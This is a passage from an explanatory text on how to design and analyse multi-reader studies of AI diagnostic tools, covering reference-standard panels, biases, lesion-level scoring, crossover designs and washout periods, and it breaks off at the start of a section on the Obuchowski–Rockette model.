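If three experts are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote is right 97% of the time. A tiebreaker panel gives the same verdicts with less work, because the third expert reads only the 18% of cases on which the other two disagree. If all three tend to make the same mistakes, neither arrangement is much better than a single expert.

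Discussion lets one expert point out what the others overlooked. It also gives "strong personalities" a large influence, according to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (2023). A staged panel limits this influence by recording each expert's answer before the discussion. Researchers can also check whether a different panel would have reached the same verdicts. In *Eustachian tube dysfunction* (2018), a study of disorders of the tube between the ear and the throat, six experts formed two panels of three, and both panels assessed the same 20 patients.

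Some researchers drop the cases on which their panel disagrees. Kellerhuis and colleagues strongly advise against this because those cases are usually the hard ones. If readers find 95% of 80 clear fractures and half of 20 disputed ones, their sensitivity is 86%, but it would be 95% if the disputed fractures were dropped.

Forcing the panel to answer yes or no can also produce wrong labels. If experts think that each of ten patients has a 60% chance of disease, labelling all ten as diseased will probably be wrong for about four of them. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in an abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, aimed to show by simulation how forced choices bias estimates of accuracy. Asking experts how sure they are would at least show how many labels are doubtful, but only 5% of the studies in the 2024 review did so.

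### Keeping the panel apart from the readers and the AI

The FDA says that panel members should not also be readers. If a radiologist who often mistakes a child's growth plate for a fracture sits on the panel, some of her mistakes may enter the reference standard, and when she repeats them as a reader they will count as correct. She would also have seen the cases before. Cotena, Ayobi and colleagues (2024) kept the roles separate in *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI*, a study of aortic dissection, which is a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Two radiologists set the reference standard, a third settled their disagreements, and three others read the scans.

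Panel members should not see the AI's output either. If they do, they may lean towards its answer in doubtful cases, and the AI and any reader who follows it will then look more accurate than they are. This is called *incorporation bias*. In 18% of the studies that Kellerhuis and colleagues reviewed, the panel did see the result of the test under evaluation. A panel with more information may make better diagnoses, but it is hard to tell which effect will be larger, so the reviewers recommend withholding the result. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, an earlier review by Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), found two studies in which panels made each diagnosis once without the result and again with it, so researchers could see how many verdicts changed.

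### What an imperfect reference standard does to the results

Take 200 wrist radiographs, half of them with a fracture. An AI tool is right about 90 of the fractured wrists and 90 of the intact ones, so its true sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The panel is equally accurate, with ten mistakes in each group. The AI's measured accuracy then depends on how many of those mistakes it shares:

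| Mistakes shared with the panel, out of ten in each group | Measured sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1 (expected if the mistakes are unrelated) | 82% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 100% |

In the second row, the panel reports fractures in 100 wrists, of which 90 are fractured and ten are intact. The AI calls 81 of the fractured wrists and one of the intact wrists positive, so its measured sensitivity is 82 out of 100. In the last row, the AI makes all the same mistakes as the panel, so it appears perfect.

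Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test accuracy*, question some writers' claim that shared mistakes always make a test look better than it is. In the example, sharing mistakes raises the AI's agreement with the panel, but its measured accuracy exceeds the true value only if more than half of the mistakes are shared. An AI that shares three of the ten mistakes in each group scores only 86%.

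Worse, an MRMC study can show a gain in accuracy that isn't real if the AI shares the panel's mistakes. Suppose an unaided reader, like the panel, correctly classifies 90% of the cases in each group. If the reader's mistakes are unrelated to the panel's, the reader scores 82% against the panel's answers. Now suppose the AI shares all of the panel's mistakes, perhaps because its developers trained it on labels from similar radiologists, and the reader adopts the AI's answers. The reader still correctly classifies 90% of each group, but the score rises by 18 points to 100%.

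When the mistakes are unrelated, a formula gives the measured sensitivity. Let Se and Sp be the true sensitivity and specificity of the reader or AI, Se′ and Sp′ those of the reference standard, and p the share of patients who have the disease:

measured sensitivity = (p · Se · Se′ + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)(1 − Sp′)) / (p · Se′ + (1 − p)(1 − Sp′))

Measured sensitivity depends on p unless the reference standard is perfect. If all four accuracies are 90% but only 10% of the wrists have a fracture, measured sensitivity falls from 82% to 50%, because half of the wrists the panel calls fractured are now intact. *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) provides a web tool for exploring such distortions. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* (Omurtag and Fenton, 2012) offers a way to correct for them that also allows for variation among interpreters.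 But any correction requires knowing or assuming something about the reference standard's errors, and researchers often have little evidence about these.

Experts often provide the reference standard in pathology, and the choice of experts can noticeably change the results. *Examination of pathologist AI interactions and their impact on pathologist accuracy* (Shamshoian et al., 2026) tested a tool that scores breast cancer samples for HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment, and found that the tool's measured accuracy depended heavily on which experts were on the reference panel.

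The same expert may also answer differently on another occasion. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, analysed labels that five readers had given to 1,144 spots on breast cancer slides, once without suggestions from an algorithm and once with them. He compared both sets of labels with the output of a different AI. Average agreement with that AI was 55% both times, but a fifth of the individual labels switched between agreeing and disagreeing with it, in nearly equal numbers each way. Since the readers always worked without suggestions first, it is unclear whether the suggestions caused the switches.

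### Verification bias

Reader studies usually draw on old cases, in which the patient's original doctor decided whether to order a biopsy. Analysing only the patients with a confirmed diagnosis can cause *verification bias*.

Suppose 1,000 women with breast symptoms have a mammogram, and 100 of them have cancer. The original radiologist flags 80 of the cancers and 90 of the 900 healthy women. All the flagged women have a biopsy, but only one in ten of the others do:

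| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, biopsy | 80 | 90 |
| Not flagged, biopsy | 2 | 81 |
| Not flagged, no biopsy | 18 | 729 |

The original radiologist's true sensitivity is 80% and specificity 90%. Among the women who had a biopsy, they appear to be 98% and 47%.

A reader study built from the biopsied women has a similar problem, even with new readers. It includes only two of the 20 cancers that the original radiologist missed, and an AI tool might help most with such cancers. It also includes too many healthy women with suspicious mammograms. Counting everyone without a biopsy as healthy would put 18 women with cancer in the healthy group, and a reader who found their tumours would be wrongly scored as having 18 false alarms. The best remedy is to follow the women without a biopsy long enough for missed cancers to become apparent.

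### What the reader records

A reader can record a decision, a rating and a location for each case. The decision should be one that a clinician would make in practice, such as whether to call a woman back for more tests. The rating, often on a scale of 7 or 100 points, measures how strongly the reader suspects an abnormality and is used to plot the ROC curve. Suspicion differs from confidence in the answer, since a reader who is certain that a wrist is intact has high confidence but almost no suspicion.

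The FDA wants sensitivity and specificity to come from the readers' decisions, not from a threshold that an analyst applies to their ratings afterwards. Readers use rating scales differently, and one may call patients back at 30 while another waits until 60. If the analyst applies a threshold of 50 to both, neither result describes what the reader would have done. The AI can also change ratings without changing decisions. Suppose a reader rates a fractured wrist 45 without the AI and 55 with it, but would order a CT scan either way. With a threshold of 50, the AI would get credit for finding the fracture, although the patient's care would have been the same. An analyst who has seen the data could also choose the threshold that makes the AI look best.

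The agency suggests asking readers for their decision first, then immediately for a rating consistent with it. Readers also need practice with the scale, since few rate suspicion out of 100 in their daily work.

Researchers also have to decide how to handle scans that a reader cannot classify. Cotena and colleagues let readers mark a scan as indeterminate and excluded such scans from the analysis. This removed five of the 100 scans, none of which had a dissection. Two of the readers had been unsure about two scans without the AI but correctly called them negative with it. Because the analysis excluded those scans, it did not count this improvement.

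### Scoring cases and scoring lesions

Suppose a radiograph shows a fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone near the base of the thumb. A reader marks the other side of the wrist, where nothing is broken, and calls the case positive. Under case-level scoring the answer is correct because the patient has a fracture, but under lesion-level scoring the reader has missed one fracture and made one false positive mark. If the AI then leads the reader to the scaphoid, the case-level score does not change, although the patient is much more likely to get the right treatment.

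Pauling and colleagues scored the same readings per finding, per image and per examination. Their radiologists drew a box around each suspected fracture, and a box counted as a correct finding if it overlapped the panel's box by at least 40%. An image with a fracture counted as correctly read if the radiologist drew a box anywhere on it. An examination, which may include several images, counted as positive if at least one of its images was positive.

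| Unit | Sensitivity unaided | Sensitivity aided | Specificity unaided | Specificity aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | 87.9% | 91.9% | 76.5% | 88.8% |
| Image | 86.4% | 90.2% | 83.1% | 92.8% |
| Fracture | 79.9% | 77.1% | 73.1% | 83.0% |

With the AI, the radiologists recognised more of the examinations that contained a fracture but found fewer of the individual fractures. On average, a radiologist using the AI marked 19 fractures they had missed unaided, but failed to mark 25 they had found unaided. Many of these children had several fractures, and missing one of three on an examination does not affect the score per examination. That score is the relevant one for deciding whether a child has any fracture, while the score per fracture matters more to a doctor who needs to know about every fracture.

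A reader's score also depends on the rule for matching marks to lesions. Suppose the panel's box measures 30 by 30 mm and the reader draws a 15 by 15 mm box in the middle of it. If the rule requires 40% overlap, the mark passes when overlap is measured as a share of the reader's box (100%) but fails when it is measured as a share of the panel's box (25%). The mark would also pass a rule that requires its centre to lie within the panel's box. The FDA lets manufacturers choose their rule but asks them to fix it before the study begins.

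Specificity is awkward at lesion level, because nobody can count the places where a fracture is absent. In the bottom row of the table, the false positives are boxes, but the true negatives are whole images. *Free-response ROC* (FROC) analysis gets round the problem by plotting the share of lesions found against the number of false marks per image. The reader marks every suspicious place and rates each mark. Take four radiographs with three fractures between them. A reader marks two of the fractures, rated 90 and 60, and two places without one, rated 70 and 30:

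| Count marks rated at least | Fractures found | False marks per radiograph |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 70 | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 2/3 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 2/3 | 0.5 |

The curve stops at 2/3 because the reader never marked the third fracture, so no threshold can include it. In the study of fragile bones, false marks fell from about 0.17 to 0.11 per image with the AI, while the share of fractures found fell from 80% to 77%. Those two points alone are not enough to tell whether the radiologists had become better at recognising fractures or only more reluctant to mark them.

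Location-specific ROC (LROC) analysis is a simpler alternative. The reader gives each case one overall rating and marks the single most suspicious location. A positive reading of a diseased case counts as correct only if the marked location is right. This works well when patients rarely have more than one lesion.

### A lower threshold or better discrimination

Even when every mark is in the right place, a rise in sensitivity may reflect only a lower threshold. A standard model of reading puts numbers on the difference. Suppose a reader's suspicion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, centred on 0 for disease-free cases and on d for diseased ones. The reader calls a case positive when suspicion exceeds a threshold t. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

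sensitivity = Φ(d − t), specificity = Φ(t), AUC = Φ(d/√2)

Since t does not appear in the formula for the AUC, a tool that changes only the threshold leaves the AUC at 0.86:

| | d | t | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 1.5 | 1.0 | 69% | 84% | 0.86 |
| AI lowers the threshold | 1.5 | 0.5 | 84% | 69% | 0.86 |
| AI improves discrimination | 2.0 | 1.0 | 84% | 84% | 0.92 |

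The two tools look equally good on sensitivity alone. A department could get the result in the second row without buying software, by asking its readers to call more cases positive. That may be worth doing when a missed diagnosis is very dangerous. However, among 1,000 patients of whom 20 have the disease, the lower threshold finds three more patients with the disease but causes about 150 more false alarms.

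AI-assisted reading of emergency CT head scans has produced a threshold shift, while a Korean mammography study by Lee and colleagues found better discrimination. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises the Korean results. With AI, the average AUC of five breast radiologists rose from 0.81 to 0.88 and their sensitivity from 75% to 89%, while specificity stayed at about 66%. The average AUC of five general radiologists rose more, from 0.68 to 0.83, also with almost no change in specificity.

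### Time, confidence and the primary outcome

An AI tool may be useful even if it does not make readers more accurate. In the aortic dissection study, the readers were right about 98% of the time with and without the software, and the main outcome was how long it took them to reach and diagnose each dissection. Cotena and colleagues assumed that all the scans arrived at once, so they calculated each scan's wait by adding its own reading time to those of the scans ahead of it. The software moved suspected dissections to the top of the list, and their average wait fell from 15.8 to 5.1 minutes.

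Only part of this reduction came from faster reading. The average time per scan fell from 21 seconds to 14, which by itself would have cut the wait to about 10.6 minutes. Most of the rest presumably came from reordering the list. Moving one scan forward pushes others back, and the average wait across all scans fell only from 17.2 minutes to 12.5. The main result covers only the 33 dissections that the software detected, and leaves out the two it missed, which would have had to wait behind every scan it flagged.

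Some studies also ask readers how confident they are. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), a study of trainee radiologists reading mammograms, recorded changes in confidence even when the diagnosis stayed the same. Greater confidence is welcome when the reader is right, but a reader who becomes more confident in a wrong answer is less likely to ask for a second opinion. Confidence is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers report it separately for correct and incorrect readings. Other studies measure how often readers follow wrong advice from the AI. The Oxford-led project registered with the COMET Initiative aims to reach agreement on a common set of outcomes.

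With so many possible outcomes, some will probably look good by chance. If an AI tool has no effect and researchers test five unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Researchers therefore name one *primary outcome* before the study starts and judge the tool by that. They have to specify it completely, including the unit of scoring. In the study of fragile bones, sensitivity rose by four points when scored per examination but fell by nearly three when scored per fracture.

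The FDA recommends including a summary of the ROC curve, such as the AUC, in the primary analysis and treating sensitivity and specificity as secondary outcomes. It also asks manufacturers to state in advance which hypotheses the study must confirm to succeed. Otherwise, if the AUC did not change, a company could point to a rise in sensitivity and say little about a fall in specificity.

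## Each reader as their own control: order, randomisation and washout

Once researchers have chosen the cases, readers and outcome, they must decide who reads which cases, in what order, and when the AI is available. Suppose one radiologist finds 90% of fractures unaided and another finds 70%, and an AI tool would raise each figure by 5 points. If the first reads unaided and the second reads with the AI, they score 90% and 75%, and the tool seems to do harm. If both read with and without the AI, each improves by 5 points, and the difference in skill between them cancels out. So does any stable difference in how readily they call a fracture. Comparing each reader with themselves also makes the estimated gain more precise.

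The drawback is that each reader has to read twice. By the second reading, they know the software and the kinds of case in the set, may be tired or bored, and may remember some of the patients. In FRACT-AI, every clinician read unaided first and with the AI a month later, so some of their improvement could have come from practice. The study of emergency CT head scans used the same fixed order. Readers learn less about diagnosis from practice if nobody tells them the right answers, but they still get used to the viewer and the rating scale, and learn how common the disease is in the set.

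### Period and carry-over effects

A *period effect* is a change between the first and second sessions that would have happened without the AI, such as an improvement with practice. A *carry-over effect* is an effect of the first session's condition on the second session's readings. For example, a reader who saw the AI mark a subtle fracture in the first session may remember the mark and find the fracture unaided in the second.

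Let μ be a reader's unaided score in the first session, τ the true gain from the AI and π the period effect. Let λU be the carry-over from an unaided first session and λA the carry-over from an aided one. The two possible orders then give:

| Order | First session | Second session | Aided minus unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided first | μ | μ + τ + π + λU | τ + π + λU |
| Aided first | μ + τ | μ + π + λA | τ − π − λA |

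If everyone reads unaided first and this leaves no carry-over, the measured gain is τ + π, and no analysis of the results can separate the two. Having half the readers start with each condition is called *counterbalancing*. Averaging the two orders cancels π and leaves

τ + (λU − λA)/2

Take readers who score 80 points unaided in their first session, with a true gain of 2 points, a period effect of 3, no carry-over from unaided reading and a carry-over of 2 from aided reading:

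| Order | Unaided score | Aided score | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided first | 80 | 85 | 5 |
| Aided first | 85 | 82 | −3 |
| Average of both | 82.5 | 83.5 | 1 |

The fixed order overstates the gain by 3 points, and the balanced order understates it by 1. Comparing only the first sessions gives the right answer, 82 − 80 = 2, because no earlier session could affect them. But this compares different readers, so it loses the advantage of using each reader as their own control.

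Counterbalancing can also make the estimate worse. If there were no period effect in this example, the fixed order would give exactly 2 and the balanced order would still give 1. The best argument for having everyone read unaided first is that readers cannot remember AI marks they have not yet seen. However, researchers cannot check from a fixed-order study whether the period effect was small.

Metz advised counterbalancing and leaving as long a gap as possible between readings, according to *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018). Counterbalancing cancels the effects of memory only if λU and λA are equal. That is plausible when comparing two X-ray techniques, because remembering either image probably helps about as much, but it is less plausible with AI. Remembering an AI mark can alert readers to something they had missed, while remembering their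 own answer mostly leads them to repeat it. AI studies therefore depend more on a long enough washout.

### What researchers can randomise

The term "randomised crossover" can mean that any of several things was randomised, including the order of conditions for each reader. In *Temporal subtraction CT with nonrigid image registration improves detection of bone metastases*, a study of software that highlights changes between two CT scans, researchers randomly assigned 18 observers to two groups of nine. One group read first without the highlighted images and then with them, and the other did the reverse, with more than 30 days between the two readings.

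Equal groups are important in small studies. If six readers each toss a coin to decide their order, they split three and three only 31% of the time, and at least five get the same order 22% of the time. With five readers starting unaided and one starting aided, the average gain in the example above would be 3.7 points instead of 1. It is safer to fix the group sizes in advance and assign readers by lot, separately for juniors and seniors if the AI is likely to help one more than the other.

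Researchers can also randomise which cases each reader first sees with the AI. In the crossover the FDA describes, researchers divide the cases at random into halves A and B. Readers interpret A unaided and B aided in the first session, then swap in the second. The algebra is the same, with two halves of the case set in place of two groups of readers. Every reader works under both conditions in each session, so a reader's bad day affects both conditions, and the number of readers need not be even.

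Swapping halves also deals with one kind of carry-over. If working with the AI makes readers better at spotting fractures in general, the improvement applies to all cases in the second session and cancels out like a period effect, but memories of particular marks do not cancel. The drawback is that readers use the AI during the first session, and what they learn from it can affect their unaided readings later the same day.

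Finally, researchers can shuffle the cases within a session, preferably anew for each reader and session. If everyone reads the cases in the same order, readers are always most tired when they reach the same patients. A repeated order may also help readers recognise what comes next. *Serial dependence in perception across naturalistic generative adversarial network-generated mammogram* describes evidence that what people have just seen influences what they report seeing now. If a faint tumour always follows an obvious one, that influence could bias every reader in the same direction, whereas shuffling spreads it across the cases.

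### Three conditions and the Latin square

Some studies compare more than two conditions. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists’ Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025), eight readers reported the same 35 chest radiographs in free text, on a structured form, and on the same form prefilled by an AI. The average time per radiograph was 88 seconds with free text, 37 with the empty form and 25 with the prefilled form. By the third session of such a study, readers have seen every radiograph twice. If all of them used the AI last, any gain from that practice would be counted as an effect of the AI.

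A *Latin square* prevents this by putting each condition in each session equally often, and the FDA suggests it as one approach to randomisation. Groups 1 to 3 below form a Latin square:

| Group of readers | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Free text | Form | Form with AI |
| 2 | Form | Form with AI | Free text |
| 3 | Form with AI | Free text | Form |
| 4 | Form with AI | Form | Free text |
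| 5 | Free text | Form with AI | Form |
| 6 | Form | Free text | Form with AI |

Three groups are enough to balance the period effect but not the carry-over. In groups 1 to 3, free text comes straight after the AI form twice and never after the empty form, so any lingering help from the AI would benefit free text more than the empty form. Groups 4 to 6 reverse these orders. With all six groups, each condition comes straight after each of the others twice.

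The number of readers then has to be a multiple of three, or of six for the full set of orders, so eight readers can't be divided evenly. Researchers can avoid this constraint by rotating cases as well as readers. *The Hidden Variable in Radiological Accuracy* had five emergency doctors read images on three different monitors, and balanced monitor use across both the doctors and the sets of images.

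### Which readers see which cases

Having every reader interpret every case twice is a lot of work. With eight readers and 200 cases, three common layouts compare as follows:

| Layout | Who reads what | Readings per reader |
|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | All eight readers interpret all 200 cases, both unaided and aided | 400 |
| Split-plot | Four pairs of readers each interpret their own 50 cases, both unaided and aided | 100 |
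| Different cases per condition | Each reader interprets 100 cases unaided and the other 100 aided | 200 |

According to the FDA, the fully crossed design has the greatest statistical power for a given number of cases. The agency also accepts other designs, such as in prospective studies, where it may not be feasible for several clinicians to interpret the same patient's images.

In a split-plot design, readers still serve as their own controls and each case still appears under both conditions. Readers are harder to compare with one another, though, because those who do badly may have had a hard block of cases. The fracture study in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands used a split-plot design with hospitals as the blocks.

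When readers interpret different cases under each condition, they never see a case twice, so they have no earlier answers to remember and need no washout. But the comparison then includes any difference in difficulty between the two sets of cases. If readers would score 3 points higher on the aided set without help, the AI appears 3 points better than it is. Giving half the readers the opposite assignment cancels this difference in the average, though not in any one reader's result. The FDA wants the cases in both arms to come from the same population, and asks for a flow chart of how researchers randomised patients and readers between the arms.

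### Sequential and concurrent reading

Researchers can avoid a second session by using *sequential reading*, in which the reader interprets a case unaided, records an answer, then sees the AI's output and may revise the answer. This suits software marketed as a second reader, which the clinician consults after finishing their own interpretation. In *concurrent reading*, the AI's output is available from the start, so an unaided reading of the same case needs a separate session.

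The two readings in a sequential design are moments apart, so day-to-day variation in the reader hardly affects the comparison. Haygood and colleagues do not count memory as a source of bias here, because the reader still has the original image on screen. They found this design in 22 of 110 experiments from two radiology journals, often in comparisons of mammography with and without computer assistance.

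Investigators cannot counterbalance a sequential design, because readers cannot unsee the AI's output. The aided answer always comes second, so it also benefits from a second look. Suppose readers first find 80 of 100 cancers, would find two more by looking again without help, and find another three because of the AI. The study would report a gain of five. Clinicians who take a second look in practice will get all five, though two of those cancers needed no software. If clinicians will have no extra time, the study overstates the gain. For second-reader software, the FDA also accepts a comparison with double reading by two clinicians, which gives the control condition a second look too.

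Readers who know they will see the AI's output may also put less effort into their first answer, or hold back from calling a doubtful case positive. To discourage this, the FDA suggests withholding the output for a random share of cases, and revealing which ones only after the reader has recorded the unaided answer. Readers then can't count on a chance to revise. Researchers draw these cases separately for each reader, so that every case still gets an aided reading from someone.

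Sequential designs are poorly suited to measuring time savings, because the aided reading includes all the time spent on the unaided one. They also cannot measure how readers search an image when the AI's marks are there from the start. A crossover can measure both, but it adds variation between sessions. The FDA wants readers in the study to use the tool as it is intended to be used, so a crossover is the natural choice for concurrent software.

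### How long readers remember cases

The FDA recommends at least four weeks between readings of the same case, and notes that a longer interval may be advisable. It says a manufacturer that prefers a different interval should provide supporting data. The guidance cites no experiment to support the four-week minimum.

Haygood and colleagues summarise experiments with gaps shorter and longer than four weeks. Observers who had seen about 20 to 40 medical images recognised them slightly better than chance after a few minutes to a few days. A gap of two days was too short to prevent memory bias with combined PET and CT scans. After 50 days, observers had no conscious memory of the images. In experiments with non-medical pictures, recognition fell sharply over the first month, but people might still remember after a year what they remembered at one month. Four weeks is therefore a reasonable guess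 between two tested gaps, and waiting much longer may make little difference.

*Radiologists’ memory as a data protection risk* (Fink, Römer and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on whether radiologists could identify patients from anonymous images. Readers reported ten chest radiographs without knowing that a memory test would follow. After a median of 35 hours, they saw follow-up radiographs of six of the same patients, mixed with radiographs of six strangers. The 33 readers in the main analysis claimed to remember 50% of the patients they had seen before and 20% of the strangers. Identical images might have been easier to recognise than follow-up radiographs, but ten radiographs are also far easier to remember than the hundred or more in a typical reader study.

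A reader may recognise a patient without remembering the answer. Readers correctly recognised 99 patients but could give the fictitious name or place in the sequence for only five of them. Fink and colleagues did not test whether readers remembered their own diagnoses, and there was no AI output to remember. The concern in a crossover study is whether a reader remembers a mark on a particular bone, and none of these experiments measured that. A reader might also look at the right place sooner without recognising the image, so the 50-day result does not rule out every effect of memory.

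A research team can run a pilot to test its washout interval, as Ahmed, Sanjid and colleagues (2026) did for *BAT-RM*, an AI system that outlines tumours and organs on CT scans for radiotherapy. In the main study, 13 cancer specialists each outlined 100 patients' scans with and without the AI, four weeks apart. The pilot, with three readers and 20 cases, had found no significant recall after 14 days, and the team doubled the interval for safety. With so few readers, a non-significant result is weak evidence that they remembered nothing. Drawing outlines is also a different task from making a diagnosis, so the result may not apply to diagnostic studies. The team also argued that detailed recall was unlikely because specialists worked through only two or three cases a week, but completing 200 outlines each in eight months would take nearly six a week.

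Many studies use a washout of two weeks or less. Haygood and colleagues examined 68 experiments from 1973 to 2016 in which memory could have affected the results, and found a median gap of 14 days. Of the 52 that gave enough information, six had no gap and only 19 had a gap of four weeks or more. At least 15 of the 68 showed one or more conditions in the same order to every reader, so any help from memory went to the later condition. Khoobi and colleagues still used a two-week minimum in 2024, and the monitor study used one week. *Bringing light to the reading room*, which compared radiologists' readings in bright and dim rooms, used a gap of more than six months. In pathology, *Validation of digital microscopy* describes gaps from a few days to many months.

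A long washout has drawbacks besides delay. Readers change jobs or lose interest, and those who stay keep learning. A first-year trainee who returns after six months has had six months of training, which could easily outweigh the effect of the AI. This improvement cancels in the average if half the trainees started with each condition, but it counts as a benefit of the AI if everyone started unaided. Some tasks may need no washout. In *Learning effects in visual grading assessment of model-based reconstruction algorithms*, radiologists rated how clearly CT images showed normal anatomy, and the researchers thought a washout might be unnecessary because nobody had to find disease.

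### Three randomised crossovers compared

Three recent AI studies all randomised something and all waited four weeks, but their designs differ considerably:

| | Prostate MRI | Aortic stenosis | Lung pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 16 | 5 | 4 |
| Cases | 480, with 30 per reader | 200, all read by everyone | 120, all read by everyone |
| How the order is balanced | Each reader swaps halves of the cases | Each reader swaps halves of the cases | Two readers start unaided, two aided |
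| Fully crossed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main weakness | Only one reader per case | First session always unaided, then aided | Only two readers per order |

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, tested a program that marks suspected prostate cancers on MRI. They randomly split 480 examinations into two halves. Each of 16 radiologists received 15 examinations from each half and read the first 15 with the AI and the other 15 without it. Four weeks later, each radiologist reread the same 30 examinations with the conditions swapped, so any period effect cancels within each radiologist. With the AI, per-patient specificity rose from 58% to 72% and sensitivity from 88% to 94%, though the difference in sensitivity could be due to chance.

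However, the 16 radiologists read 30 examinations each, which makes 480, so only one radiologist read each patient's scan. This is the extreme case of a split-plot design, with 16 blocks of one reader each. A radiologist who did badly, or whom the AI helped unusually little, may just have had an unusual set of patients. The team also compared sensitivity and specificity with a chi-square test, which ignores the crossover's pairing by treating the aided and unaided readings as if they came from different patients.

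The second study, *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), tested software that looks for a severe narrowing of the heart's outlet valve. Five cardiologists each read 200 echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart). A computer randomly chose 100 scans for each cardiologist to read unaided in the first round, half from patients with the disease and half from patients without it. But every cardiologist read the unaided scans before the others. The researchers then explained the purpose of the study and trained the cardiologists to use the AI, which was available for the other 100. After four weeks, the cardiologists read all 200 again, each scan under the opposite condition.

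The team chose this order so that the first 100 readings would come from cardiologists who knew nothing about the AI, which makes them closer to ordinary work than unaided readings usually are. But in the first session, the effects of practice and fatigue are mixed with the effect of the AI. The swap after four weeks balances differences between the two sessions, but not changes during the first. Average reading time fell by 1.4 minutes with the AI, from 6.0 to 4.5. If getting used to the electronic form made the cardiologists a minute faster during the first session, and this did not happen in the second, half a minute of that saving would not be due to the AI. The main outcome, the AUC, rose from 0.865 to 0.883, with a confidence interval for the gain of −0.001 to 0.037. Practice or fatigue could have raised or lowered this gain.

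The lung pathology study is closest to the textbook design. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology*, asked four pathologists to tell cancers that had started in the lung from cancers that had spread, with and without an AI system called LitePath. One junior and one senior pathologist read all 120 cases unaided first, and the other junior and senior started with the AI. Because the team reported each pathologist's accuracy, anyone can compare the two orders:

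| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Aided | 95.4% | 94.6% |

Each pair had one junior and one senior pathologist. The pair who started unaided gained 9.2 points with the AI, and the pair who started aided gained 10.0. If practice had inflated the result, the first pair should have gained clearly more. If memories of the AI's answers had helped the second pair, their unaided accuracy should have been higher than the first pair's, but it was the same. Reading times show no sign of a practice effect either. The first pair saved about 10 seconds per case with the AI and the second about 11.5. With two pathologists in each order, differences between individuals could still hide a period or carry-over effect of a few points. An effect that size would matter little for a gain of nearly ten points, but it could account for all of a gain the size of FRACT-AI's.

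### Readers who already use AI at work

A washout puts time between two readings of the same case, but readers may still use AI every day at their own hospitals during those four weeks. If regular use changes how clinicians read without help, the change affects all their unaided readings, whichever condition comes first.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) looked for such a change in *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*. Three senior radiologists had originally reported 980 chest CT scans before they had any AI for that task. They then used software that detects lung nodules, which are small spots that can be early cancers, for about 26 months. After giving it up for the study, they reread their own 980 scans without it, and read them once more after three months without AI:

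| Reading | Scans with at least one reported nodule |
|---|---|
| Original reports, before any AI | 37.8% |
| After about 26 months of AI use, without it | 26.5% |
| After three further months without AI | 43.2% |

Most of the change was in nodules of 5 mm or less. One explanation is that the radiologists had come to rely on the software for small nodules and searched for them less carefully, then regained the habit of careful searching once the software was gone.

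The study cannot establish this, because it has the weaknesses of any fixed-order design. All three radiologists went through the stages in the same sequence, and there was no comparison group that had never used AI. The original reports were part of patients' care, whereas the radiologists did the later readings for research, from the images alone. The final rate was also higher than the original rate, which recovery alone would not explain. The radiologists had read the same scans three months earlier, and they may have become more willing to report tiny spots. The study had no reference standard, so it is not known how many of the extra nodules were real.

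If the drop reflected a loss of skill, a crossover with these radiologists would compare aided reading with weakened unaided reading. The measured gain would include the points lost in both orders, so counterbalancing would not remove them. A four-week washout wouldn't either if the radiologists kept using AI at work. Even a month without AI might not be enough, because Wu and colleagues measured the rate only at the start and after three months, which leaves the recovery time unknown.

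Whether δ is an error depends on the decision being made. A hospital that already relies on the software should count the loss if it wants to know what would happen if the software failed. A hospital considering the software for staff who have never used it should leave the loss out, and needs a study whose readers are also new to the software. Playford and colleagues, for example, recruited only cardiologists who had never used their software.

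## Analysing the results and choosing the sample size

If 30 clinicians each read 150 cases with and without an AI tool, they produce 30 × 150 × 2 = 9,000 readings, but these readings are not independent. Most of the clinicians will miss a barely visible fracture, and their misses largely repeat the same information about one case. Similarly, a clinician's tendency to rarely report fractures affects all 300 of that clinician's readings.

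Ignoring the correlation between readings of the same case can make a confidence interval far too narrow. Suppose 30 clinicians each read 75 cases with a fracture, giving 2,250 readings of fractures in each condition, and the true sensitivity is 80%. If the readings were independent, the standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the truth) would be √(0.8 × 0.2/2,250), or 0.8 percentage points. If any two clinicians' results on the same fracture have a correlation of 0.4, the variance, which is the square of the standard error, grows by a factor of 1 + 29 × 0.4 = 12.6, and the standard error rises to 3.0 points. The 2,250 readings then provide about as much information as 179 independent ones, and an analysis that ignores the correlation will produce a confidence interval less than a third as wide as it should be.

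An MRMC analysis has to allow for the correlations between readings that share a reader or a case. In *Reader Study Designs and Analysis*, a seminar at the FDA, Gallas (2022) describes the aim as results that generalise to the populations of both readers and cases.

### The Obuchowski–Rockette model

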